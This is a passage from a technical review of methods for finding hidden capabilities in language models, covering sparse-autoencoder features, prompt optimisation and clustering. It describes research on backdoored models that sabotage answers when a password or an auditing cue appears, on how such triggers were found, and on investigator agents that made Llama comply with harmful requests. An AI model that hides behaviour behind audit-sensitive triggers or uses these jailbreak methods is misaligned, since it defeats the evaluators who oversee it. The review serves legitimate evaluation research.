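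If a state is far from the archive only in a direction that the SAE never learned, the count of new features will be zero. The reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert$ gives some warning, because it is large when the SAE describes a state badly, but it is also large for garbled text. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find gaps only for concepts in the SAE, that the labels are automatic guesses, and that retraining an SAE can produce different features. An SAE trained mostly on ordinary text may well lack features for the rare skills that a search is most meant to find.

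Strict filters can also discard useful prompts. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, the prompt that best brought out a hidden ability contained meaningless filler text, so a filter against gibberish would have removed it.

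## Writing prompts to activate chosen internal features

Once researchers know which features their prompts have never activated, they can write new prompts aimed at those features. Bohacek and colleagues only listed the concepts that benchmarks miss, while Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, generated the missing texts.

### Filling in the missing features

Their method, FAC Synthesis, starts with two collections of text. The seed data is the collection they want to improve, and the anchor data is a broader one that represents what the task involves. They score a dataset by its feature activation coverage (FAC), which compares the task-relevant features it activates with those the anchor data activates:

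$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|} .$$

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes every text, and an SAE with 65,536 features reads its internal states halfway through the network. For each feature, the program stores the greatest strength it reaches on any token of the text. The feature counts as active if this exceeds a threshold $\delta$.
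2. GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, describes what they have in common, and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. The program lists the relevant features that the anchor data activates and the seed data does not.
4. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from the description. The program measures how strongly they activate the feature and picks one strong and one weak example.
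5. The language model sees this pair and writes more texts. The program discards any that do not exceed $\delta$ and keeps the strongest of the rest.

One feature, for example, responds to questions about whom or what to rob, and the generator wrote a query asking what to steal from a rich neighbour. Another responds to the word "According", and GPT-4o mini correctly judged that feature irrelevant to detecting toxic queries. The pair of examples in step 4 helps because a description gives only the topic. At every threshold, texts written with the pair covered more of the missing features than texts written from the description alone.

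Li, Wu and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. It found 214 missing features for detecting toxic queries, 312 for predicting which replies people prefer, and 2,004 for following instructions. For steering, which means pushing a model towards or away from a behaviour by editing its internal states, it found only 5 for flattery and 7 for self-preservation. They fine-tuned Llama models on the new texts and compared the results with seven other ways of generating training data, using the same number of examples for each:

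| Task and measure | Baseline without synthetic data | Best other method | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic queries (area under the precision–recall curve) | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Preferred replies (accuracy) | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Steering, two tests (accuracy gap between pushing towards and away) | 16.7 and −2.0 points | 21.3 and 23.3 points | 40.7 and 40.0 points |
| Instructions (wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length) | 1.8% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

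The lead on toxic queries is within the margin of error, and the other methods' steering results varied widely between runs. The gain on instructions is more convincing, because about 2,000 examples produced a win rate similar to a well-known dataset's with 300,000.

Coverage itself seems to explain part of the improvement. When Li, Wu and colleagues wrote texts for 30%, 60%, 90% and then 100% of the missing features, the toxicity detector improved each time. Writing more texts for the same features helped much less. This is better evidence that coverage helps than the image classifier studies provided, but it concerns the different question of which texts a model should learn from.

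FAC Synthesis is a method for making training data, so its use for finding capabilities is an inference. The gains came from training on the texts, so they do not show what the model could do beforehand. To adapt the method, someone would have to turn the texts into tasks, give them to the subject model without training it, and check the answers.

The list of missing features is also limited to those that some text in the anchor data already activates. If no text in the data activates a feature, GPT-4o mini has no passages to describe, and the generator has no target. A rare ability could easily depend on such a feature.

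The targets are also not very specific to one model. Features taken from Llama improved training data for Qwen2-7B-Instruct more than Qwen's own features did, by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. This is convenient, but it suggests that the features mostly track the subject matter of the texts, which was also a concern with Competency Gaps. Li, Wu and colleagues add that features from a single layer may not be enough for reasoning that depends on many layers.

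### Strong activation or fluent text

FAC Synthesis asks only that a text activate a feature somewhat. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested how strongly a program can activate a chosen feature while still producing readable text. Their benchmark has 715 tasks:

- 205 ask for text that activates a given SAE feature as strongly as possible.
- 500 ask for a new sentence in the middle of a short story, so that the model predicts a different next word. These appear to be 100 handwritten stories with five possible target words each, and the main results use only one word per story.
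- 10 use models with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The program knows the behaviour and has to find the trigger.

The simplest automatic method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), computes which replacement of a single token would most increase the activation, makes the change, and repeats. It usually ends with gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) adds a reward for fluency and looks for the text $t$ that maximizes

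$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i ,$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation, $n$ the number of tokens, and $p_i$ the probability that a language model gives to the $i$-th token. A larger $\lambda$ produces more natural text and usually a weaker activation. EPO runs with several values of $\lambda$ at once, which gives a range of compromises.

Because EPO changes one token at a time, it can get stuck at a text that no single change improves. Graham and colleagues developed two versions that make larger changes. EPO-Assist sends the current texts to GPT-4o every 50 steps and asks for new candidates. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random selection of the others, then has a second model fill in the rest.

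For comparison, Graham and colleagues used passages from ordinary text that activate each feature strongly, and asked GPT-4o to write a prompt after reading those passages and a description of the feature. The detailed results cover the 102 features that came from the model Gemma 2 2B. Among texts that met the fluency limits, the average peak activations were as follows, where 1 is the strongest that the known passages reach:

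| Method | Average peak activation |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 |
| EPO | 3.11 |
| GCG | 2.11 |
| Passages from ordinary text | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 |

Graham and colleagues set generous fluency limits, accepting a cross-entropy (the average of $-\log p_i$) between 3 and 9. With natural logarithms, 9 means that the model gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 8,000. They chose the range to match human-written text, and their measure agreed closely with people's ratings on a small sample. But they acknowledge that the measure favours generic sentences and repeated words.

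The story tasks reversed the ranking. GPT-4o changed the predicted word more than EPO did in 87.5% of stories, and it wrote better sentences. GPT-4o had the target word to guide it, and a person told that a hiker should end up injured rather than triumphant could also write a suitable sentence. When the goal is to maximize a number inside another network, a language model has no direct way to find out which text does so.

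#### Why an unnatural prompt is weak evidence

Suppose EPO finds a jumble of words that activates a feature for medical advice at four times its usual maximum. No patient would type such a prompt, and changing one word might remove the effect. The later layers also receive a state unlike any they processed in training, so the model may not respond as it would to a real medical question.

An unnatural prompt can reveal a capability, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' filler text did, but only if the model answers correctly. The feature tasks in ContextBench do not involve an answer, so an unnatural prompt that succeeds at one of them is at most a clue to a capability.

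The backdoored models are a harder test because the search has to find something a person hid. Some of them answered science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt. The one-word password "flower" appeared in 5.1% of EPO's outputs and 2.5% of GCG's. Neither method found the longer passwords "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Part of a password has no effect, so changing one token at a time gives the search no sign that it is getting closer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token passwords.

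EPO also failed to find a broader trigger, which was text suggesting that someone was auditing the model. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple detector on the model's internal states, using examples with and without this trigger, and used EPO to find prompts that maximized the detector's output. These prompts made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. A good internal target can evidently make the search far more effective, but building this one required examples of the trigger.

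### Training a model to write the prompts

Another approach starts from a description of what the subject model should do. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, worked with researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley on "investigator" models that learn to write prompts for this purpose. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, give the investigator a target response $y$ and have it write a prompt $x$. They train it to maximize

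$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid y)\big] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_m(x)\big] ,$$

where $p_m$ is the subject model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, and $p_\theta$ is the investigator. The opening term is the reward for making the target response likely. The $\beta_1$ term is the investigator's entropy, which is high when it writes many different prompts for the same target, and the $\beta_2$ term penalizes prompts that the subject model finds improbable.

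In training, the subject model first responds to a large set of ordinary, existing prompts, and the investigator learns to predict each prompt from the response. The investigator then writes several prompts for each target and learns to favour those that make the target more probable, through a form of reinforcement learning called direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO increased the reward, but the investigator increasingly wrote prompts that asked the model to repeat the target. Its entropy fell from 0.90 to 0.40. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues therefore trained a series of investigators, each with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written:

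$$r(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{prev}}(x \mid y) .$$

Here $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the average of the earlier investigators. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a familiar prompt with log-probabilities of −1 for the target and −20 for the prompt itself scores $-1 + 10 = 9$. An unfamiliar prompt with −3 and −40 scores $-3 + 20 = 17$, which is higher even though the prompt makes the target less likely. Later investigators wrote prompts that opened with a table of facts or a natural lead-in to the target. ACD similarly uses its archive to reject tasks that resemble earlier ones.

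The series as a whole had an entropy of 1.43. Its average prompt was less effective than DPO's, but the best of several was more effective. Variety is therefore useful when researchers can try many prompts and keep the best, as they would when searching for capabilities.

With 25 attempts at each target, the investigators got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard test. They also elicited from it 85% of a set of common misconceptions and 81% of a set of behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. Reinforcement learning mattered most where Llama resisted, raising success on harmful requests from 42% to 98%. The initial training alone was enough to elicit 82% of the misconceptions and 76% of the psychiatric behaviours.

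The investigators may have learned some of their skill from people, because their initial training for the harmful requests used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include users' attempts to get around refusals. When Li, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced WildChat with synthetic conversations, the investigators still succeeded on every request with Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of requests for which their prompts also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 0%.

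#### Looking for a kind of question

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of queries instead of single prompts. One model describes a category, such as queries in Chinese about family roles, and another writes many realistic queries that fit it. The subject model answers them, and a reward model scores how badly each answer violates a stated principle, such as not being sexist. The category's score combines the scores of its queries, so one unusual query has little effect.

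Across seven models and 12 principles, the two search methods consistently found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. One model was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when the question was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. However, the comparison used the same reward model that guided the search, so part of the advantage could come from the reward model's mistakes.

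These results are about tendencies, but the method would also suit capabilities. A category of tasks that a model solves reliably is close to what people mean by an ability, and a user who writes a new task in that category should get a similar result.

#### The need for a target

Investigators and category searches both need someone to specify the behaviour first. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues took their targets from a test of misconceptions and a psychiatric manual, and Rahn and colleagues took their principles from the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Neither method would target author identification unless somebody had already thought of it. Feature-guided search takes its targets from the SAE's dictionary instead, and a search for unfamiliar states needs no target.

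An agent can have a target and still get no signal to learn from. *Transluce*, 3Blue1Brown's profile of the lab, reports that the lab's agents have found models that encourage self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. It also describes the rewards in such training as extremely sparse or even absent. If no prompt produces any trace of the behaviour, the agent cannot tell which came closest. Hidden capabilities that appear under only one unusual wording would cause the same difficulty.

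### How optimisation goes wrong

All these methods generate many prompts and keep those with the highest scores, so they also select for anything that inflates the score. Suppose a feature's activation is the sum of two independent parts, the text's real relevance to a concept and some quirk, such as a response to certain punctuation. If both parts follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of the amount by which the top prompt's activation exceeds the mean comes from the quirk. Trying more prompts raises the top score but does not reduce that share.

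In one ContextBench story task, a politician proposed a healthcare plan, and the aim was to make the model describe it as "rash". EPO produced a nearly meaningless sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made the word likely in its medical sense. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO inserted the target word itself into the new sentence. A program can easily forbid the target word, but ruling out every unintended meaning is harder.

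In a search for capabilities, the equivalent trick would be to put the answer in the prompt. One of the investigators' targets was a passage about the red panda, and DPO produced a prompt that almost copied it. If the target were the solution to an equation, such a prompt would get a high reward but show only that the model can copy. Rahn and colleagues counter a related trick with a filter that lowers the score of queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. A capability search could likewise reject prompts that contain the answer, or test each successful wording on new problems.

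The scoring model is another weak point. One of the misconceptions was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person horror story about being bitten, and the subject model continued in the same style. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues present the result as a hallucination, but most readers would call it fiction. The researchers acknowledge that investigators sometimes exploited the models that judged them, and found that too many rounds of DPO could make the investigator produce gibberish.

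A wrong feature label can mislead even a search that measures activations correctly. In ContextBench, the published description of one feature misled GPT-4o because the feature responds mostly to the number "1". FAC Synthesis would partly guard against this by discarding texts that don't activate the feature. But if a few texts on the described topic contained a "1", the program would keep them and count the topic as covered. Li, Wu and colleagues report that people mostly agreed with the model about which features were relevant, but this agreement does not rule out such mistakes.

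Researchers could test a feature's label by writing texts on the described topic without the suspected cue, and texts on other topics with it. Strongly optimised prompts can suggest which cues to try. For example, based on passages from ordinary text, one feature seemed to detect recent celebrities, but EPO produced prompts mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly.

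## Clustering internal states into candidate capabilities

When a single prompt produces an unfamiliar internal state in a model, researchers can't tell which property of the prompt made the state unusual. If thirty prompts produce similar unfamiliar states, researchers can look for what the prompts have in common and guess at an ability. Clustering algorithms can find these groups, but most also return groups when the data contains none, and the results depend heavily on choices researchers make beforehand.

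### From vectors to groups

The first choice in clustering is what each point represents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), each point was one sentence of reasoning from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The experimenters averaged the states of the sentence's tokens at layer 15, which gave a vector of 2,880 numbers. They took a sample of 25,000 sentences and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each vector to 100 numbers. These kept 77.84% of the variance.

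The other 22% may matter in a search for rare abilities. A feature that has strength $s$ on a share $p$ of prompts, and zero on the rest, contributes $s^2p(1-p)$ to the variance. A feature with strength 1 on half of the prompts contributes 0.25, while one that is ten times as strong but active on only one prompt in a thousand contributes 0.10. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it would tend to discard the rare feature first.

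The next choices are a distance and an algorithm. The gpt-oss experimenters scaled every vector to length one and then used k-means. This algorithm places $K$ centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It tries to minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - c_{k(i)} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $c_{k(i)}$ is the centre to which point $x_i$ belongs. Every point gets a cluster, however badly it fits.

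K-means also tends to divide large groups before it isolates small ones. Suppose 10,000 ordinary states form a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in one direction, and 30 states that share a rare ability lie 5 units away in another direction. With two centres, separating the 30 states would lower the sum of squared distances by about 750. Splitting the ordinary states in half would lower it by about 6,400, so k-means splits them and leaves the rare states inside one of the halves.

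HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that ACD uses, looks for dense regions and labels everything else as noise. It found better-separated clusters than k-means in gpt-oss's sentences, but it labeled 77.1% of the sentences as noise, so the experimenters preferred k-means with 12 clusters. A search could miss a rare ability with either method, because k-means can absorb it into a large cluster and HDBSCAN can discard it as noise.

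Spectral clustering starts from a table $W$ of similarities between all pairs of points, treated as a network in which similar points are strongly linked. It computes $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each point's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each point new coordinates that place weakly linked groups far apart, and k-means then clusters the points using these coordinates. The method can keep together a long, curved group that k-means alone would split, but, like measures of surprise, it becomes very slow for large collections of prompts.

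Both k-means and spectral clustering need to be told how many clusters to make. A common guide is the silhouette score,

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)} ,$$

where $a_i$ is the average distance from point $i$ to the rest of its cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the point clearly belongs where it is. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered models' solutions to mathematics problems, tried every number of clusters from 5 to 12, and kept the one with the highest average score. That range suits broad styles of reasoning. An ability that one prompt in a thousand draws on would probably need far more clusters.

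### When layout outweighs content

With SAE features, researchers can ignore the strengths and compare only which features two prompts activate. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of features that both prompts activate divided by the number that at least one of them activates:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

Suppose prompt A activates features {1, 2, 3}, prompt B activates {2, 3, 4} and prompt C activates {7, 8}. A and B share two of their four distinct features, so their similarity score is 0.50, while A and C share none and score 0. If A and C, but not B, are also laid out as tables with headings, the layout activates the same four formatting features in both. A and C then share four of nine features, while A and B share two of eight, so A is closer to C than to B.

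| Pair | Content only | With four formatting features | With those features at one-tenth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The last column shows one remedy, giving formatting features less weight. But this requires someone to decide that formatting is unimportant, and occasionally it matters, as with the unusual prompt format that improved chat models' chess. Giving less weight to common features avoids that decision, but it makes a rare layout count for more.

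Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in real data in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. When they clustered short film descriptions by all their SAE features, the groups reflected how the descriptions began. One group contained descriptions starting with "A" or "An", another those starting with "The story of", and another those starting with the main character's name. Ordinary text embeddings grouped the same films by genre.

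Prompt length also distorts Jaccard similarity. If one prompt activates 10 features and another 100, their similarity cannot exceed 0.1, even when the longer prompt activates every feature the shorter one does.

### Why a map is a poor place to cluster

Many studies use t-SNE to display their clusters in two dimensions, but ACD ran HDBSCAN on the t-SNE output itself. Some of the boundaries between its 25 task clusters may therefore be artifacts of t-SNE.

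t-SNE first turns distances in the original space into probabilities. The chance that point $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)} .$$

For $n$ points, the algorithm combines the two directions into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$. It computes a similar quantity for the positions $y$ on the map,

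$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}} ,$$

and moves the points around to make $\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as possible.

t-SNE chooses each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. Sparse and dense regions can then look equally crowded on the map, which is a serious problem for HDBSCAN because it defines clusters by density. If the perplexity is low, only a few neighbours of each point matter, and t-SNE can break an even cloud of points into clumps. It can also put unrelated groups next to each other, because pairs of distant points have a $p_{ij}$ near zero and add little to the sum. The arrangement of separate groups therefore depends largely on the points' starting positions.

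No choice of settings can remove all distortion from a flat map. In 100 dimensions, 101 points can all be the same distance apart, but on a flat map only three can. If the vectors for a dozen prompts were equally far apart, any map would place some closer together than others, and a clustering algorithm could group those together. It is safer to cluster the original vectors, or a moderate reduction such as 100 principal components, and to use the map only for visualization.

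### Naming clusters and checking that they last

Language models usually name the clusters, and they can produce a plausible name for almost any set of prompts. Jiang and colleagues tested the names by asking a language model to sort the texts again using only the clusters' descriptions, then counting how many texts it put back in their original cluster. In one run on users' prompts with 50 clusters, the model put back every text from the cluster described as recommending films similar to specific video games, but none from the cluster of simple "What is the capital of" questions, although that name seems just as sensible.

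The gpt-oss experimenters compared their clusters with labels that described what each sentence was doing in the reasoning. The normalised mutual information between the two groupings was 0.131, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The experimenters therefore numbered the clusters instead of naming them, which was sensible because a name such as "planning" would have suggested a much closer match than they found.

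A cluster should also reappear when researchers slightly change how they produce it. K-means and t-SNE start from random positions, so the simplest check is to run them again with different random seeds. The mathematics study ran k-means from 10 starting positions, but with one fixed seed for the whole procedure. The 10 starts help find a good solution and the fixed seed makes it repeatable, but neither shows whether another seed would give the same groups.

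Researchers can test stability in four steps:

1. Draw two random samples, each with 80% of the prompts, and cluster them separately with different seeds.
2. For each cluster in the first run, find the cluster in the second that overlaps with it most, counting only prompts that are in both samples.
3. Compute the Jaccard similarity of the two clusters' members. If both have 30 members and they share 24, it is 24/36, or 0.67.
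4. Repeat this many times, and do the same with data in which the values of each feature have been shuffled among the prompts. A real cluster should be clearly more stable than those from the shuffled data.

Scoring each cluster's stability separately is important because a score for the whole grouping will hardly change if 30 of 10,000 prompts move to different clusters, yet those 30 may be the ones that mark a hidden capability. Sampling can also make small clusters disappear. A cluster of 30 prompts has about 24 members in an 80% sample, so HDBSCAN would usually discard it if the minimum cluster size were 25.

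Stable clusters can still be uninteresting if, for example, they only separate English text from Welsh. As further controls, the mathematics study asked a judge whether typical members of a cluster shared an approach, and calibrated the judge with other solutions from the same source of problems. It also compared prompts that prescribed an approach with prompts that were only reworded. If rewording moves a solution to another cluster as often as changing the approach does, the clusters probably reflect wording.

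### What SAE features add to text embeddings

Jiang and colleagues developed their method as a general tool for analysing text. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text, and an SAE with 65,536 features decomposes the model's internal states at layer 50. The method takes each feature's highest activation across the text's tokens, reduces it to present or absent, and applies spectral clustering to the Jaccard similarities between texts. To group texts by a particular property, a researcher can keep only the features whose labels resemble a phrase describing it.

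They tried this on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Ordinary text embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money, time or counting objects. An encoder that takes instructions grouped them in much the same way, even when instructed to focus on the style of reasoning. The SAE method, using the 500 features most related to step-by-step reasoning, instead grouped solutions by whether they used "First" and "Then", used "so" and "since", or went straight through the calculations.

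These SAE clusters were new in the sense that their texts were barely grouped together in the ordinary embeddings. They were also somewhat blurred: when the language model sorted the texts again, it put 55% to 75% of each SAE cluster's texts back in the same cluster, compared with 94% and 98% for two of the three embedding clusters and 42% for the third. Because people wrote the GSM8K solutions, the clusters describe how people explain arithmetic, not how a model does it.

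Two further tests used texts whose correct groups were known. The SAE method could sort 960 artificial news paragraphs by topic, sentiment, time frame or style, whichever was requested, while the other embeddings kept grouping them by topic. Neither the SAE method nor the other embeddings recovered the sentiment or emotion of real tweets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SAE's dictionary of features may bias the groups. If an SAE has many features for sadness and few for surprise, two sad texts can look less alike than a sad text and a surprised one.

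#### Comparison with language models

Jiang and colleagues compared SAE features with language models on two tasks other than clustering. The first was to describe how one set of texts differs from another. The SAE method used between an eighth and half as many tokens as the language model, and the differences it found between models' answers were larger on average. When the researchers knew the true difference, neither approach was clearly better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the language model scored 0.90 for film genres and the SAE method scored 0.75. For tones of voice, the language model scored 0.78 and the SAE method scored 0.80.

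The second task was to find traits that unexpectedly occur together. The researchers planted examples, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, in a large collection. When these examples made up 1% of 10,000 texts, a language model given the texts in ten batches detected the Croatian pattern in only one. The SAE method recovered the planted patterns by counting which features appeared together.

This counting also showed that, in the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to accompany features for hope in the answers. This happened because many of the mathematical answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu-3 with new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase and sometimes used it in answers to programming questions, especially questions that had several parts and involved a character.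 The language model they used for comparison had missed the pattern.

Another comparison covered five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 ordinary prompts. Each generation gave more nuanced answers that mentioned trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to offer personalized follow-ups. In 185 role-play prompts, newer models increasingly treated objects as people, and GPT-5 almost always did.

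These findings all concern tendencies, and the internal states come from Llama, even when GPT-5 wrote the text. Researchers can therefore use the tool on closed models, but it can only group what is already visible in their answers. A search for hidden capabilities would need an SAE trained on the subject model itself.

#### Clustering descriptions instead

LLM-driven feature discovery is a simpler method that clusters text descriptions instead of internal states. A language model reads part of a conversation and describes 10 to 20 notable features, such as a typo, a persona or a change of mind. An encoder turns each description into a text embedding, an algorithm clusters the embeddings, and a language model names each cluster based on 100 random members.

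In a short exploratory project, researchers applied this to 100,000 conversations with Google's Gemini models, treating the users' messages, the models' reasoning and the answers separately. Some clusters were quite specific. In one, the model considered whether a scenario was real or a role-play, and in another it got stuck in a loop. The researchers then tried to use the features of the users' messages to predict those of the reasoning and answers. They mostly failed, and the successes were obvious, such as Portuguese answers following Portuguese messages.

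The descriptions are easier to understand than SAE features and cover larger units of text, but they cost more to produce and have no direct connection to the model's computation. If a description omits something in a conversation, the clusters cannot reflect it. The project did not compare the method with an SAE on the same task. That comparison would be useful because studying internal states is only worth the extra work if it reveals groups that a careful reader of the text would miss.

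### Looking for skills in gradients

Two prompts can have similar internal states because they share a subject, even if the model handles them quite differently. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to group examples by the computation they require. They hypothesize that models learn many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that larger models do better because they learn more of them.

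Their method uses gradients. For a token $y_i$ that follows the text $x_i$, the gradient $g_i$ lists how much the model's prediction error would change with each of its parameters. If the model uses the same parts to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues scale each gradient to length one, giving $\hat{g}_i$, and convert the angle between each pair into a similarity between 0 and 1:

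$$\hat{C}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\hat{g}_i \cdot \hat{g}_j)}{\pi} .$$

Gradients in the same direction score 1, unrelated ones about 0.5 and opposite ones 0. Spectral clustering then groups the tokens.

Michaud and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 tokens and the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open models for research. The model has 19 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. With 400 clusters, many but not all were coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason, but some were more abstract. One cluster contained predictions that continued numbered sequences, so the predicted tokens were different numbers.

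The theory also predicts how common each skill should be. The $k$-th most common one should be needed for a share

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of tokens, where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, which makes the shares add up to 1. The rate at which larger Pythia models improve implies that $\alpha$ is about 0.083. On a logarithmic plot, cluster sizes should then fall with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which is compatible with the theory mainly because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

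If the formula is right, the thousandth most common skill would be needed for only about one token in 22,000, so a random sample of 10,000 tokens would probably contain no example of it. The experiment was even less likely to reveal hidden capabilities because it used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with high confidence, and predicting them takes skills that ordinary text already brings out.

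Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the method is neither very principled nor scalable. Each gradient has one entry per model parameter, so storing 10,000 gradients for a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 320 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The method also assumes that predicting each token depends on a single skill, which they consider unlikely. As model size increased, predictions of most tokens improved in several stages, as if several skills were involved.

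#### From clusters to circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) adapted this method to Pythia-70M, clustering passages by the model's activations, its gradients or both. A program then identified a circuit for each cluster, meaning the network of SAE features that produce the model's prediction. This gave thousands of circuits without anyone choosing a behaviour in advance.

The circuits showed that some coherent-looking clusters combined several mechanisms. In one cluster, the model predicted the word "to" before a verb. One feature in its circuit promoted "to" after words that often take an infinitive, while another was active on the objects of verbs and prepositions. In a second cluster, the model predicted the next item in a sequence. The model relied partly on general features for succession and partly on narrow ones that detected a pattern such as "A3" earlier in the text and copied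 from it. A person reading only the examples would have reported one skill in each case. The study describes evaluating its clusters and circuits as an open problem.

Later work has started to address this by clustering examples of known origin. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of four kinds of task, including arithmetic and sequence completion. On all three models tested, every cluster contained examples of only one task. Some clusters contained only one variant of a task, but others mixed variants. These tasks look very different in writing, so separating them is easier than finding unknown skills in ordinary text.

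*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) used an even simpler test, with 500 prompts in each of 20 languages. It compared how well k-means and other algorithms grouped the prompts by language, using SAE features from layer 0, the start of the network. Vocabulary alone identifies most languages, so success on this test would be weak evidence that an algorithm can find capabilities.

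*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports hundreds of patterns in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The paper represents each token by its susceptibilities, which roughly measure how parts of the network respond to changes in the data. Several of the clusters it describes are about form, such as the beginnings and ends of sentences, and others involve mathematics or code.

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) samples many continuations of one prompt and clusters them by both their meaning and the internal features that contributed to them. Using both revealed groups that did not appear with either one alone, and steering experiments suggested that the features influence what the model writes. This method could suit a search for hidden capabilities, because a model may show an ability in only a few of its possible answers.

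### The most prominent feature

Clustering tends to find whatever varies most, which need not be what the researcher wants. The clearest demonstration comes from attempts to find out what a model knows to be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labelled examples. It answers each question with both "Yes" and "No", records the internal state for each version, and learns to turn these states into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Since exactly one answer is right, the two should add up to 1 and neither should be close to one half. The method therefore minimizes

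$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 ,$$

averaged over the questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy these conditions just as well. For example, let $g$ be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = g$ and $p^- = 1 - g$. Both terms are then zero for every question, although $g$ has nothing to do with truth. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found settings in which unsupervised methods learned a more prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future methods to have similar trouble, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

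Their result concerns knowledge, but the same problem probably affects capabilities. The language, subject and layout of prompts in a mixed set are likely to be much more prominent than the skill each prompt requires. As with novelty scores, comparing only prompts in the same language and layout would help. Researchers can also remove the most prominent directions before clustering. Making hundreds of clusters instead of two may also reveal less prominent features, but it leaves hundreds of candidates to test.

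### Are SAEs suited to discovery?

SAEs have done badly in several careful comparisons, so it is unclear whether a search should rely on them. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a simple classifier did no better with SAE features than with the model's raw internal states on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four methods that detected them better than an SAE, including asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at steering a model's answers towards a concept. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

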